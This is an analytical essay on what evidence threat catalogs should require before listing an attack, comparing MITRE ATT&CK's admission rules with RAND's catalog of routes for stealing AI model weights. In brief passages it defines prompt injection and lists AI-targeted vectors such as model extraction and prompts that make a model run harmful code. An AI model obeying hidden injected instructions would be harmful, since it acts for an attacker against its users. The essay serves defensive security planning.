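# What evidence a threat catalog should require: observed techniques and hypothesized attack vectors

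## What a threat catalog is and what supports an entry

A threat catalog is a published, structured list of ways attackers can reach a goal, such as breaking into a company's network or copying a secret file. The best known is ATT&CK, from the American nonprofit MITRE. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper that explains its design, MITRE started the catalog in 2013 and opened it to the public in 2015 with 96 entries. It now has more than 200. *Adversary Models*, a digital forensics course page from Portland State University, calls it the industry standard for describing what intruders do. Other catalogs cover a single kind of target. For example, *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organization RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a trained AI model.

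One reason to keep such a list is to give analysts a shared vocabulary. If one analyst writes "lateral movement" (going from machine to machine inside a network) and another writes "network pivot", nobody can match findings across cases and teams, as Portland State University points out. People also use these lists to decide what to watch for, test and build, so an attack missing from the list can easily be left out of those plans. A catalog therefore needs an admission rule that states what evidence its editors require before they list an entry. MITRE bases ATT&CK mainly on reported attacks, while RAND also accepts some attack routes that experts only think likely.

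### Techniques, procedures and attack vectors

ATT&CK describes an attack at several levels. A tactic is the attacker's short-term goal, such as obtaining login details. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, such as dumping the credentials that an operating system keeps in memory. A procedure is one attacker's specific way of carrying out a technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, to get inside the Windows process that handles logins and copy credentials from its memory.

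One technique can have many procedures. For example, an intruder who wants to know how a network is set up can run the Windows program ipconfig or get the same details through PowerShell. A defender who watches only for ipconfig will miss the intruder who uses PowerShell. Most of the catalog's evidence is in its procedures, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as observed uses of a technique by real attackers. Each technique's page lists examples.

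Each entry in RAND's catalog is an attack vector, a distinct route that helps an attacker reach, access or copy a protected asset. Security people often describe a whole intrusion as a "kill chain", the series of steps from first research on the target to the finished theft. RAND includes only the steps that directly bring the thief closer to the asset, and some of these, such as bribery and armed break-ins, need not involve a computer. ATT&CK instead covers the behavior of outside intruders in computer networks, and Strom and colleagues write that it is "not an exhaustive enumeration of attack vectors against software." A route's absence from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that the route is harmless.

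### Detecting known attackers and designing new systems

MITRE built ATT&CK for a research project in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of MITRE's own network while another team tried to catch them. MITRE measured success by how well the defenders detected documented behavior. Much of the catalog's use is still similar. Analysts write software rules that flag a technique, investigators label the traces of a break-in with technique names, and testers replay a real group's methods to see whether the defenses detect them. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* describes tests in which the testers pick a real threat, run its techniques in a logical order, and vary the procedures to find out whether a product detects the behavior or just one version of it.

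A catalog used for detection gains a lot from a strict admission rule, because a reported attack comes with details such as the tools, the commands and the logs it left. Analysts can stage an attack that nobody has reported and study its traces, but they have to guess at the procedure a real attacker would choose. Detection also doesn't require acting on every entry. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, and one of their examples is the Valid Accounts technique, in which an intruder logs in with a genuine user's account. Staff use valid accounts all day, so an alert on each login would be useless without further context.

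People designing a new data center or a new way of storing a secret, by contrast, have no intruder's traces to study because the system doesn't exist yet, and they are choosing protections against attackers who may arrive years later. RAND made its list of vectors for such design work. Its researchers asked experts how feasible each vector was for attackers of different strength and used the answers to help set five levels of protection. Some of those protections take years to put in place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, advises companies that may one day need the highest levels to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers.

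The division is more between uses than between documents. Companies also use ATT&CK to find gaps in their defenses and decide where to spend money, and Strom and colleagues list security engineering and risk management among the fields that have adopted it. An entry with enough support for one use can have too little for another.

### Why anyone would steal model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Producing them takes a great deal of computing power, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) by RAND's estimate. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.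 The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to infer it from the weights.

Whoever holds a copy of the weights can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, emphasized this risk in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, naming the development of biological weapons as one possible misuse. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation does not copy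 the original weights, but its use on this scale leaves little doubt that rivals want what these models can do.

The public record of stolen or leaked model weights is much smaller. In 2024 RAND knew of one leak of a model that ranked among the strongest of its day, or two on a looser count, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Two leaks provide very little evidence of how an intelligence service would steal weights, so a list of possible methods has to draw on other kinds of evidence.

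### What an entry can rest on

Security researchers distinguish attacks in the wild from proofs of concept. An attack is in the wild when a real attacker has used it against a real target. A proof of concept is a working demonstration by researchers or testers, with no known use by an attacker. The distinction depends on who carried out the attack and against whom, and hardly at all on whether it worked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA applies it to software flaws. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* treats a public proof of concept as relevant to how easily someone could exploit a flaw, but not as evidence that anyone has. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker who tries a flaw on a decoy machine and fails still counts as exploiting it, while a researcher's demonstration does not.

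The claim that attackers break in by using other people's passwords needs little defense, but it shows how the kinds of evidence differ. ATT&CK has an entry called Valid Accounts, RAND has a category for compromised credentials, and the 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes password guessing in its sample list of threats. The best support for such an entry is a public incident report, in which an investigator explains what the intruder did and how the investigator knows. Other people can check such a report, but one exists only where somebody noticed the break-in and chose to publish.

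A narrower claim is that an attacker uses an engineer's stolen password to copy the weights of a leading AI model. For this claim, reports about banks and hospitals are analogous evidence, a record of a similar attack on a different kind of target. How well this evidence transfers depends on what made the original attack work. A password opens an account at an AI company in much the same way as at a bank, so the evidence for the login step transfers well. The evidence for the copying step transfers less well, because the weights of a leading model can fill terabytes of storage, and RAND notes that this size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Until somebody reports such a theft, the narrow claim is a hypothesized vector, a listed route with no known use in the wild against the kind of target the catalog covers. The broad claim, that attackers use stolen passwords to copy data, is about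 as well established as anything in computer security. Much of the dispute over whether an attack is "real" is about how narrowly the entry is worded.

If a company reports a theft only to the police, the evidence is a non-public report, which reaches a catalog, if at all, through people who have seen it. RAND listed a small number of vectors because several experts testified that real cases existed, although the proof was not public. Readers can't check such testimony, and they usually can't tell whether the experts know of separate cases or the same one.

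The company might instead hire testers, who reach the weights by tricking an engineer into giving up a password. This proof of concept shows that the route was open on that system that day, but not that a thief would bother to use it. Herley (2016) makes this point about passwords in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, noting that looking over someone's shoulder as they type may take an attacker far more effort than guessing the password or recording keystrokes, yet still work in certain circumstances.

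Expert judgment can fill the gap when none of this evidence is available, though unevenly. The experts RAND consulted differed relatively little about ordinary digital break-ins, including those that use stolen credentials. They differed widely about physical access, human spies and side channels, which leak information through a computation's timing or physical effects, such as power use. They also agreed more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can. So they agreed most about the attacks for which incident reports are probably easiest to find, where a catalog least needs expert judgment.

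The weakest support for an entry is theory alone, such as the argument that somebody will guess a six-letter password because it is short enough to guess. Herley reports using a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the theory, since somebody could still guess the password later.

An editor can grade entries by their evidence instead of setting a single cutoff. NIST offers organizations a five-step scale for their own use. A threat is "confirmed" if the organization has seen it, "expected" if its peers or partners have, "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it, "predicted" if a trusted source has only predicted it, and "possible" if a somewhat credible source has described it. The scale reflects how close the sighting was to the organization and how credible the source is, but it has no separate step for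 laboratory demonstrations. MITRE has added maturity labels to the entries of some newer catalogs, and these distinguish demonstrated techniques from observed ones.

### Two errors and who pays for them

The editors of a catalog can leave out an attack that someone will use, or they can list one that nobody ever will.

Omitting an attack from a threat catalog harms the victim, because analysts have written no rule to catch it and designers have left the route open. If model weights are stolen, the harm can spread well beyond the company, because the thief can misuse a working copy against anyone and the company can't recall it. For this reason, RAND worries about letting each company's security team choose which threats to consider, since an occasional blind spot could harm people who had no say in the choice.

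An entry for an attack that never comes does less harm at any one moment, but the harm recurs, and it falls on the people who have to live with the protection. Such entries take up analysts' time. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* warns that listing every possible hazard can overwhelm analysts if their organization is new to managing risk, and CISA's *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies on fixing software flaws, steers them away from thousands of flaws that attackers may never use. Ordinary users are burdened too. Herley cites a calculation for someone who follows the common advice to use a different strong password for every account. With 100 accounts and 40 random bits per password, that person must memorize 4,525 bits (4,000 for the passwords and about 525 for which password goes with which account), which is like learning pi to 1,362 places.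 At an AI company, the burden could include shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to reshape how an organization works.

An omission can be discovered, at least when someone detects the attack, but Herley argues that the opposite error never can. Proving a protection unnecessary would require finding a secure system that lacks it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that nothing bad has happened to it so far. So people can justify adding protections by observing or imagining new attacks, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley concedes that a protection that makes no visible difference may still be worth having. For example, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. As a partial solution, he suggests that whoever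 recommends a protection should state the conditions under which it ought to make a visible difference, so that a failure to see one would count against it.

Both errors matter more when a catalog is used for design. MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year, so it can add a missing technique at the next release, and an unused one takes up some of analysts' attention in the meantime. A wrong guess about a building may last for decades. This is a reason both to loosen the admission rule and to tighten it, because designers have a greater need to plan for attacks before they are reported and to avoid building defenses against implausible ones.

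Attacks with a known history can show how much evidence a catalog should require before listing an attack, given how readers will use the catalog. For each one, we can check what evidence existed and when, whether a rule requiring a reported attack would have admitted it in time to help, and whether a looser rule would also have admitted many techniques that attackers never used.

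## How MITRE ATT&CK admits techniques

MITRE's current guidance for people proposing an ATT&CK entry is close to "observed attacks only", which is how people often sum up the catalog's admission rule. The paper that explains the catalog's design has a looser rule, under which editors may list a technique that no attacker is known to have used. Anyone who copies ATT&CK's approach for another catalog has to decide which rule to use.

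### A list for scoring an exercise

The rule goes back to the detection exercises for which MITRE built the catalog. These were part of the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), a project begun in 2010 on the assumption that an intruder had already got in. MITRE scored the defenders on documented behavior, as Strom and colleagues explain, so it needed a list of that behavior. The team playing the intruder used ATT&CK to plan its moves, and the defending team used it to measure its progress. An invented technique would have made the score less informative, because a failure to catch it would have shown little about how the defenders would do against a real group.

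The first version mainly covered Windows networks, and the 2015 public release sorted its techniques under nine tactics. In 2017 MITRE added Mac and Linux computers, mobile devices, and a companion list called PRE-ATT&CK, which covered what attackers do before they break in. It added cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020.

Strom and colleagues note that fewer reports describe persistent groups attacking Linux and Mac systems than Windows. They therefore let ATT&CK's editors also use reports of other attacks, provided that the technique fits the way persistent groups usually behave.

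### Four kinds of support for a technique

The 2020 edition of the paper calls its criterion "empirical use". Most of the catalog comes from public reports about advanced persistent threats, the security industry's name for skilled groups, often working for governments, that stay inside a network for a long time. Strom and colleagues want this tie to real incidents to keep out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. They then sort the evidence for a technique into four categories:

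- **Reported:** public sources describe its use in the wild.
- **Reported, non-public:** only private sources describe its use, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using it, but reports are missing for some reason. For example, people may hold circumstantial evidence that they can't share without exposing a source. The editors use their discretion, based on the credibility of whoever supplies the information.
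- **Unreported:** no source of intelligence, public or private, describes any use. This category can include new research that red teams (testers who play the attacker) have published and used. The editors use their discretion, based on how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to use it.

The phrase "observed attacks only" leaves out the last category. Suppose a tester publishes a new way to switch off a popular antivirus program, and nobody has reported an attacker using it. Under the paper's terms, MITRE's editors could still list it, because it defeats a common defense and attackers have picked up published red-team techniques before. In listing it, they would be forecasting that attackers are likely to use it. RAND's experts also make a forecast when they judge whether a route to model weights is feasible, but RAND publishes scores, while MITRE's editors decide case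 by case.

Readers of ATT&CK can't easily tell which category of evidence an entry rests on. The 2018 edition by Strom and colleagues lists every field on a technique's page, and none of them records this. Procedure examples show that a technique has been reported, but a page without any could reflect a private report, a well-founded suspicion or a conference talk.

### What makes a source good enough

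The paper sets a stricter standard for attributing a technique to a particular group. Each attribution should have a public reference so that users can trace the information and judge the source. Security company blogs are the most common references. The editors will also accept a personal blog or a Twitter post if they consider it reliable, and they prefer original reports to secondhand accounts.

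To judge reliability, Strom and colleagues ask whether the source is consistent, has been right before, and has the respect of other analysts. They also ask whether it contains spelling or grammatical errors, whether its analysis states its confidence and gaps without leaping to conclusions, and whether other sources corroborate it. They don't set a passing score. On *Contribute*, its instructions page for people proposing additions, MITRE asks for at least one public reference when someone reports that a group uses a technique, so a single good report can be enough, though corroboration helps.

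MITRE excludes all leaked or classified information, from any company or government, as a basis for its threat intelligence. Readers couldn't check classified material anyway, but the rule also excludes leaked documents that are public and authentic. The catalog therefore omits some of the most direct evidence of what intelligence agencies do. The 2018 edition did not include this ban.

This ban is consistent with the paper's category for non-public reports if a private report supports the technique and a public one supports the claim about the group. For example, a company could tell MITRE in confidence that an intruder used a method already known from public research, and the editors could count that report toward an entry without naming the intruder.

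Strom and colleagues also warn analysts not to fill in details that a report leaves out. Malware often sends messages to its operator over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, which normally goes through a numbered channel called port 80. An analyst who reads that some malware used HTTP might reasonably record port 80 as well. Strom and colleagues advise against this unless the report mentions the port or no other explanation is possible, because attackers sometimes use unusual ports such as 8088. If analysts recorded such guesses, a catalog of observed behavior would gradually fill with assumptions.

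### Why SQL injection has no entry of its own

An attack doesn't always get its own entry, even when the evidence for it is good. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites. Some badly written sites pass visitors' input straight to their database, so an attacker can type database commands in place of a name or a search term, and the database will run them. The right commands let the attacker change records, get into the system, or make the server download more malicious code.

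ATT&CK's assessment of SQL injection considers how attackers use it, what kind of behavior it is, and how defenders would respond. Attackers certainly use it to get into web servers that face the internet. They might also use it to move between machines inside a network, but reports of that are scarce. SQL injection exploits a software flaw, whereas many ATT&CK techniques misuse something that works as intended. Attackers can get a malicious command to a database in many ways, but defenders look for all of them in much the same places, such as web and database logs, and safer programming prevents a large share of them.

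ATT&CK classifies SQL injection as a variety of an existing technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, and includes it in that technique's description. It lists SQL injection under initial access rather than movement inside the network because initial access is the reported use.

The paper's other worked example is process injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code inside a harmless program that is already running. It gets its own entry, with its variations as sub-techniques, because many groups use it, its core behavior differs from related tricks, and catching it requires monitoring programs as they run. In both examples there was plenty of evidence of use, and the decision depended largely on whether defenders would need to treat the behavior separately.

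According to MITRE, many contributions strengthen an existing entry instead of creating a new one. Searching ATT&CK's technique names is therefore a poor way to find out whether MITRE considers an attack real. The number of techniques is also not a count of known attacks, so comparing it with the 38 vectors on RAND's list means little.

### A stricter rule for new entries

The four categories appear almost word for word in the 2018 edition, so the exception for published research was in place early. The 2020 edition made one small change to the exception, adding "by adversaries" to the "likelihood of use" that editors consider. Red teams also use techniques, so the new wording makes clear whose use matters.

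MITRE goes much further on its current contribution page. It writes, "We do not add hypothetical techniques, lab-only proofs of concept," and also excludes behavior that only red teams have used. Contributors must supply references or other evidence that real adversaries used a technique, and explain how it differs from what ATT&CK already describes. In an older, undated copy of *Contribute*, MITRE also asked for behavior in the wild, but listed no exclusions and welcomed "other relevant information".

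Read literally, the current page excludes techniques in the fourth category. It doesn't rule out private evidence, but MITRE prioritizes contributions with clear public references, so a technique based on a confidential report is harder to get accepted than the 2020 paper suggests.

MITRE's other pages differ from the contribution page. The FAQ still says MITRE uses public research on new techniques that closely resemble what attackers commonly do, since new methods "often get used in the wild quickly". The contribution page itself refers readers to the design paper, with its four categories, for an account of MITRE's approach. Most likely, the contribution page states the current policy and the other texts are out of date. The FAQ is outdated in at least one other respect, since it divides ATT&CK into two parts, for enterprise networks and mobile devices, and omits the third, for industrial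 control systems, which MITRE's release notes include.

The stricter rule applies to new proposals, and the page doesn't mention any review of techniques admitted earlier on research alone. So although most entries probably describe reported attacks, some older ones may not.

### How much evidence the current entries have

MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for the October 13 release, lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the main part of ATT&CK, which covers enterprise networks. The part for mobile devices has 78 techniques and 47 sub-techniques, and the part for industrial control systems has 78 and 26, for a total of 935 entries. The release also describes 182 attacking groups and 61 campaigns.

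| Release of the enterprise catalog | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 219 | none | 219 |
| October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 |
| April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

The number of top-level techniques has hardly changed since 2018. Nearly all the growth is in sub-techniques, which MITRE introduced in 2020, partly by moving narrow techniques under broader ones. These narrower entries are more useful to someone writing a detection rule, but each needs its own evidence. A report that mentions stolen credentials, for example, may not specify how the attacker stole them.

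MITRE's release notes give no figure for entries without a procedure example. The nearest available measure comes from Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), which compared multiple sources' reports of attackers' behavior. A third of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques did not appear in any of these sources during the study period. Only 1% of the sub-techniques appeared in at least five sources, compared with 23% of the techniques.

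MITRE may still have evidence for the third of its techniques missing from Cyentia's sample, since an entry can rest on an older incident or on a report outside that sample. Cyentia also lists underreported sub-techniques among the main difficulties of working with ATT&CK, so the 85% partly reflects how analysts write their reports. Still, the figures suggest that a single reported use, perhaps many years ago, can keep a technique on the list long after attackers have stopped using it. A strict admission rule produces a list of current threats only if someone also checks for continued use.

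### AI-related techniques in 2025 and 2026

For most of ATT&CK's history, there were few attacks on AI systems, or attacks using them, for it to cover. The October 2025 release still focused on other things. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes its biggest changes as improvements to detection guidance. ThaiCERT's summary of the release, *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025), mentions new techniques for cloud databases, Kubernetes (software that manages large numbers of applications across servers) and the automated pipelines that build and release software, but no AI techniques.

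The security company SCYTHE links three new techniques in ATT&CK's April 2026 release to attackers' use of AI tools in documented operations: Generate Content, Query Public AI Services and Social Engineering. The release also added an account of a campaign that an AI system orchestrated.

One of these, MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), covers attackers who use chatbots and similar services to research their targets. Its two procedure examples easily meet the strict rule because each describes specific activity by a named group. APT42, a group that researchers link to Iran, used language models to find official email addresses for its target lists and to look into potential business partners. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used them to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts to which it could send tailored fraudulent emails.

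The entry is of little use for detection, however. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) says that much of this activity happens where the target can't see it, and advises defenders to focus on related stages of an attack, such as the break-in itself. The intruder's conversation with a chatbot leaves a trace with the company that runs the chatbot but not on the victim's network, and the company decides whether to publish it.

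Some AI companies report on customers who use AI in attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a year of investigations at Anthropic into attackers who used AI, and matches their behavior to ATT&CK techniques. It concludes that the patterns challenge the common assumption that analysts can judge how dangerous an attacker is from technical sophistication or the number of techniques used. The paper shows that ATT&CK's admission rule can adapt to a new kind of attack, but also that the rule can depend heavily on a few companies' willingness to report on their own customers.

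Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, hoping that the system will follow them. Like SQL injection, it entered the catalog as a sentence inside a broader entry. According to a comparison of releases by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center at MITRE, the April 2026 entry on invisible text characters mentioned that some attackers may use them to hide prompt injections in emails and documents.

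By October prompt injection had its own entry. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide for security exams, lists it among nine additions in that month's release. The number fits MITRE's totals, which rose by five techniques and four sub-techniques. MITRE describes the release as adding "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", along with a campaign in which intruders used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. Its summary doesn't give the evidence for the prompt injection entry. Under the contribution page's rule, the entry should be based on at least one real attack, and a reader who wants to rely on it can look for that attack among its procedure examples.

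### The case for waiting for a real attack

In a talk listed in the program of *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, MITRE's conference for ATT&CK users, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues that attackers have relied on largely the same small set of techniques for years. If he is right, past intrusions are the best guide to next year's, and an analyst with limited time who studies exotic possibilities is neglecting more probable attacks. Cyentia's finding that only 23% of techniques appeared in five or more sources also suggests that attackers repeat themselves. Both the talk and the finding rely on attacks that somebody detected, however, so they leave out attackers whose methods nobody recognizes. Donohue himself lists defenders' uneven visibility among the things that distort their view of how attacks are changing.

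The rule also lets analysts who disagree about whether an entry belongs in ATT&CK settle the question by reading the report it cites. They can't check an expert's hunch this way, or the confidential cases that RAND's experts vouched for. Being able to check matters more because many contributors to ATT&CK work for companies that sell security products. These companies benefit from drawing attention to the attacks their products stop, and requiring real incidents limits how much they can shape the catalog to that end.

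Tests based on reported attacks are also more informative, because a defense that fails one has failed against something an attacker actually did. Strom and colleagues credit this grounding in real threats, and ATT&CK's focus on imitating attackers and measuring defenses, for how the security community came to see and use the catalog.

### What the rule costs

The usual objection is that the catalog is always late. Before a technique can enter ATT&CK under the strict rule, an attacker has to use it, and someone has to notice and share what happened. MITRE then has to accept the evidence and add the technique in one of its half-yearly releases. Many attacks never get through all these steps. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and some state operations have gone undiscovered for years.

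The FAQ's remark that attackers quickly adopt new published methods can support either listing techniques early or waiting for proof. If adoption is quick, a catalog that waits leaves defenders exposed when a warning would help them most. But quick adoption also means that proof should arrive soon, so the editors lose little by waiting, and they avoid listing published methods that attackers ignore. Which effect is larger depends on how soon someone detects the first uses. Detection may take weeks for a noisy technique that criminals use against thousands of companies, but it could take much longer for a quiet one that an intelligence service saves for a few targets.

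MITRE also gives priority to commonly used behavior, which makes sense for a catalog that serves thousands of ordinary networks but gives rare attacks on rare kinds of targets lower priority. If an intelligence service stole the weights of a leading AI model by some new method, ATT&CK's editors could reasonably handle the report after one about a new technique that criminals were using against hospitals. Even a prompt entry would come too late for the first victim, and the first theft of model weights may do most of the damage.

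ATT&CK's techniques are general, which reduces the harm from this delay. A thief who came in over the network to steal model weights would probably log in with a stolen account, look around, collect files and send them out. The catalog already covers these steps. Its more serious gaps are methods that don't resemble any documented intrusion.

MITRE's design paper answers the objection by stating that ATT&CK is not a complete list of attacks. Strom and colleagues refer readers who want a fuller list of attacks on software to two other MITRE catalogs, CAPEC for attack patterns and CWE for software and hardware weaknesses. Consistent with this, they warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist because they consider it unrealistic for an organization to cover every technique.

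That is a fair answer to a critic who expects ATT&CK to list everything, but a less convincing description of how people use the catalog. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, reports that organizations increasingly judge their security by how many ATT&CK techniques they cover, and that vendors build the catalog into their products and marketing. An organization that works this way can raise its score without considering any attack outside the catalog. MITRE can't prevent this, but it means ATT&CK's omissions have practical consequences, whatever the design paper advises.

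### Catalogs for fields with few reported attacks

The 2020 edition offers a second answer in a section on applying ATT&CK's method to other fields. Some fields have little or no intelligence about attackers, either because nobody collects and publishes it or because no attackers are active there. Strom and colleagues name building control systems as a possible example. A catalog for such a field can borrow ATT&CK's structure of tactics and techniques, but much of its content may have to be theoretical behavior or the work of red teams. Strom and colleagues consider this exercise valid and potentially useful, but they don't consider the result an ATT&CK model.

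They treat a catalog outside the field of computer networks the same way, even if it has plenty of evidence. Their example is AMITT, a Credibility Coalition project that describes misinformation campaigns. Like ATT&CK, it can draw on real cases, but it covers a different kind of adversary.

This distinction lets analysts presume that a technique in ATT&CK has some connection with real intrusions, a presumption that would weaken if MITRE filled new sections with guesses. But a separate catalog that borrows ATT&CK's grid of tactics and techniques looks as well founded to readers as the original, even if half its entries were proposed in a workshop. MITRE has since published separate catalogs for 5G networks and embedded devices, where readers face this problem in practice.

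Model weights are a clear example of the first of these cases. By 2024, only one or two leaks of leading models were known, so a catalog of weight theft that followed ATT&CK's current rule would have contained almost nothing except steps borrowed from intrusions into other kinds of targets.

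## RAND's lists of ways to steal AI model weights and research insights

The list in *Securing AI Model Weights* would be almost empty under ATT&CK's rule, so RAND's researchers used a looser one. They accepted evidence from attacks on other kinds of systems, and where they found none, they relied on experts. Expert judgment therefore affects which attacks are on the list, and expert ratings of each attack's feasibility affect what an AI company would have to build.

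### The rule for listing a vector

RAND's researchers took candidate vectors mainly from published work and from the experts they interviewed. They looked for evidence that someone had used each vector successfully in a real attack on a digital system, and listed the vector if they found any.

Without such evidence, a vector could still qualify if a majority of the experts who commented on it considered it "nascent but likely". RAND gives several AI-specific attacks as examples. A vector could also qualify on the private testimony of more than one expert, and RAND included a few advanced methods used by some states on this basis.

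Where direct evidence was missing, the researchers added analogous examples to help readers judge whether the attack was feasible. They didn't treat these examples as grounds for including an attack in the list.

This rule is closer to the four categories in MITRE's design paper than to ATT&CK's current policy, except that RAND's researchers asked outsiders to judge the attacks not known to have been used.

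The researchers interviewed 32 experts, according to the methods chapter (31 according to the conclusion). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. There were also six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. At the scoring stage, most of them commented on fewer than half of the vectors. If the same was true when the researchers were choosing vectors, the majority that supported an entry could have been a handful of people.

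The researchers also excluded attacks that someone stealing weights is less likely to need, such as poisoning a model's training data. An attack vector may therefore be missing from the lists for reasons unrelated to the evidence for it.

### What the examples show

RAND writes that the vast majority of the vectors "have been deployed in real-world environments", and an appendix gives examples for all 38. The appendix doesn't label vectors by how they qualified for the list, but sorting them by their examples gives a rough count of each kind.

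About 32 of the listed methods have been used at least once by a real attacker, spy or government, if we include a few cases that rest on official accusations. Another five are supported only by research demonstrations or known laboratory methods: flaws in machine learning software, prompts that make a model run harmful code, model extraction (working out the weights from a model's answers), distillation, and breaking into tamper-resistant hardware.

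The remaining vector is organizationally approved access, in which a company's leaders agree, often secretly, to give an outsider sensitive material. Its only example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court authorization.

The boundaries between entries are blurry. For example, the appendix describes real attacks through flaws in Ray, a software framework that many AI companies use, under the entry for tampering with the machine learning supply chain. These attacks fit at least as well under the entry for existing flaws, and listing them there would raise the count from 32 to 33.

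The four AI attacks without a real case probably qualified through the expert majority. In its entry on tamper-resistant hardware, RAND describes methods such as freezing memory chips with liquid nitrogen to recover encryption keys, and writes that skilled state attackers could carry out this kind of attack. Readers can't tell whether that entry rests on private testimony.

None of the examples is a theft of a leading model's weights. The closest is a demonstration in which researchers used ordinary paid access to several OpenAI models to recover their embedding matrices, which are one part of the weights. RAND's introduction mentions the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, but the appendix doesn't use them as examples. So most of the vectors have been observed in some attack, but all or nearly all are still hypothesized as ways to steal the weights of leading models.

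How much this matters varies by vector. One entry covers poorly secured extra copies of sensitive data, and its examples include attackers who found backups of Uber's user database in a less protected system. This evidence transfers well to AI companies, where the same mistake is easy to imagine because training a model can leave behind intermediate copies of the weights and researchers may make copies of their own.

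The example for an armed break-in is a raid on a Chicago data center, where burglars incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It shows that people can overpower a guard, but thieves who wanted the weights would also have to find the right machines and get past the encryption.

RAND's example of a military takeover is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers forced their way into data centers across the country. The soldiers belonged to Myanmar's own army, whereas most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that wants to steal the weights unnoticed. All three vectors qualified on public evidence, but the evidence is much better for the unsecured copies.

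### How the feasibility scores work

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. For each attack vector, it gives each class a feasibility score from 1 to 5. The last column below shows how many vectors first score above 1 in each class.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Vectors first scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | one person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | 10 |
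| OC2, opportunistic professionals | one capable person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | 5 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | 14 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, one year | up to $10 million | 8 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion | 1 |

Insiders are in OC3 despite having much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, because they already have access and defending against them takes a comparable investment.

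A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections, such as multifactor authentication and commercial security software. A leading AI company with a large security team should be harder to attack than the scores indicate. If a vector consists of beating a particular defense, RAND assumes the victim has it.

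RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief directly closer to the weights, even if more steps remain, so the scores don't measure the chance of a complete theft. If a theft required three independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, all three would succeed only about 22 percent of the time. But a determined attacker can try more than once. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would score 1, yet ten independent attempts would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. RAND notes that the total risk rises with the number of attempts but doesn't include this in the scores.

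The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to act. RAND writes that seizing a building by force wouldn't be too difficult for an organization with an army, yet a military takeover scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, probably because of the enormous cost and the retaliation it would provoke. If a government came to see a model as vital to its security, the score could rise even if the government's abilities stayed the same.

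It's less clear which attacker the experts had in mind. In explaining its method, RAND says each score represents the member of the class most capable of that attack, but a note under the table describes "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. The difference is largest for OC3. A disgruntled researcher with access to the weights may be much better placed to steal them than a criminal gang, while the gang may be much better at finding software flaws. Under the first reading, each OC3 score describes whichever of the two is stronger at that attack, so no real attacker would match the whole column.

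To set the scores, the researchers asked the experts for estimates, then showed them tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could discuss their differences. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

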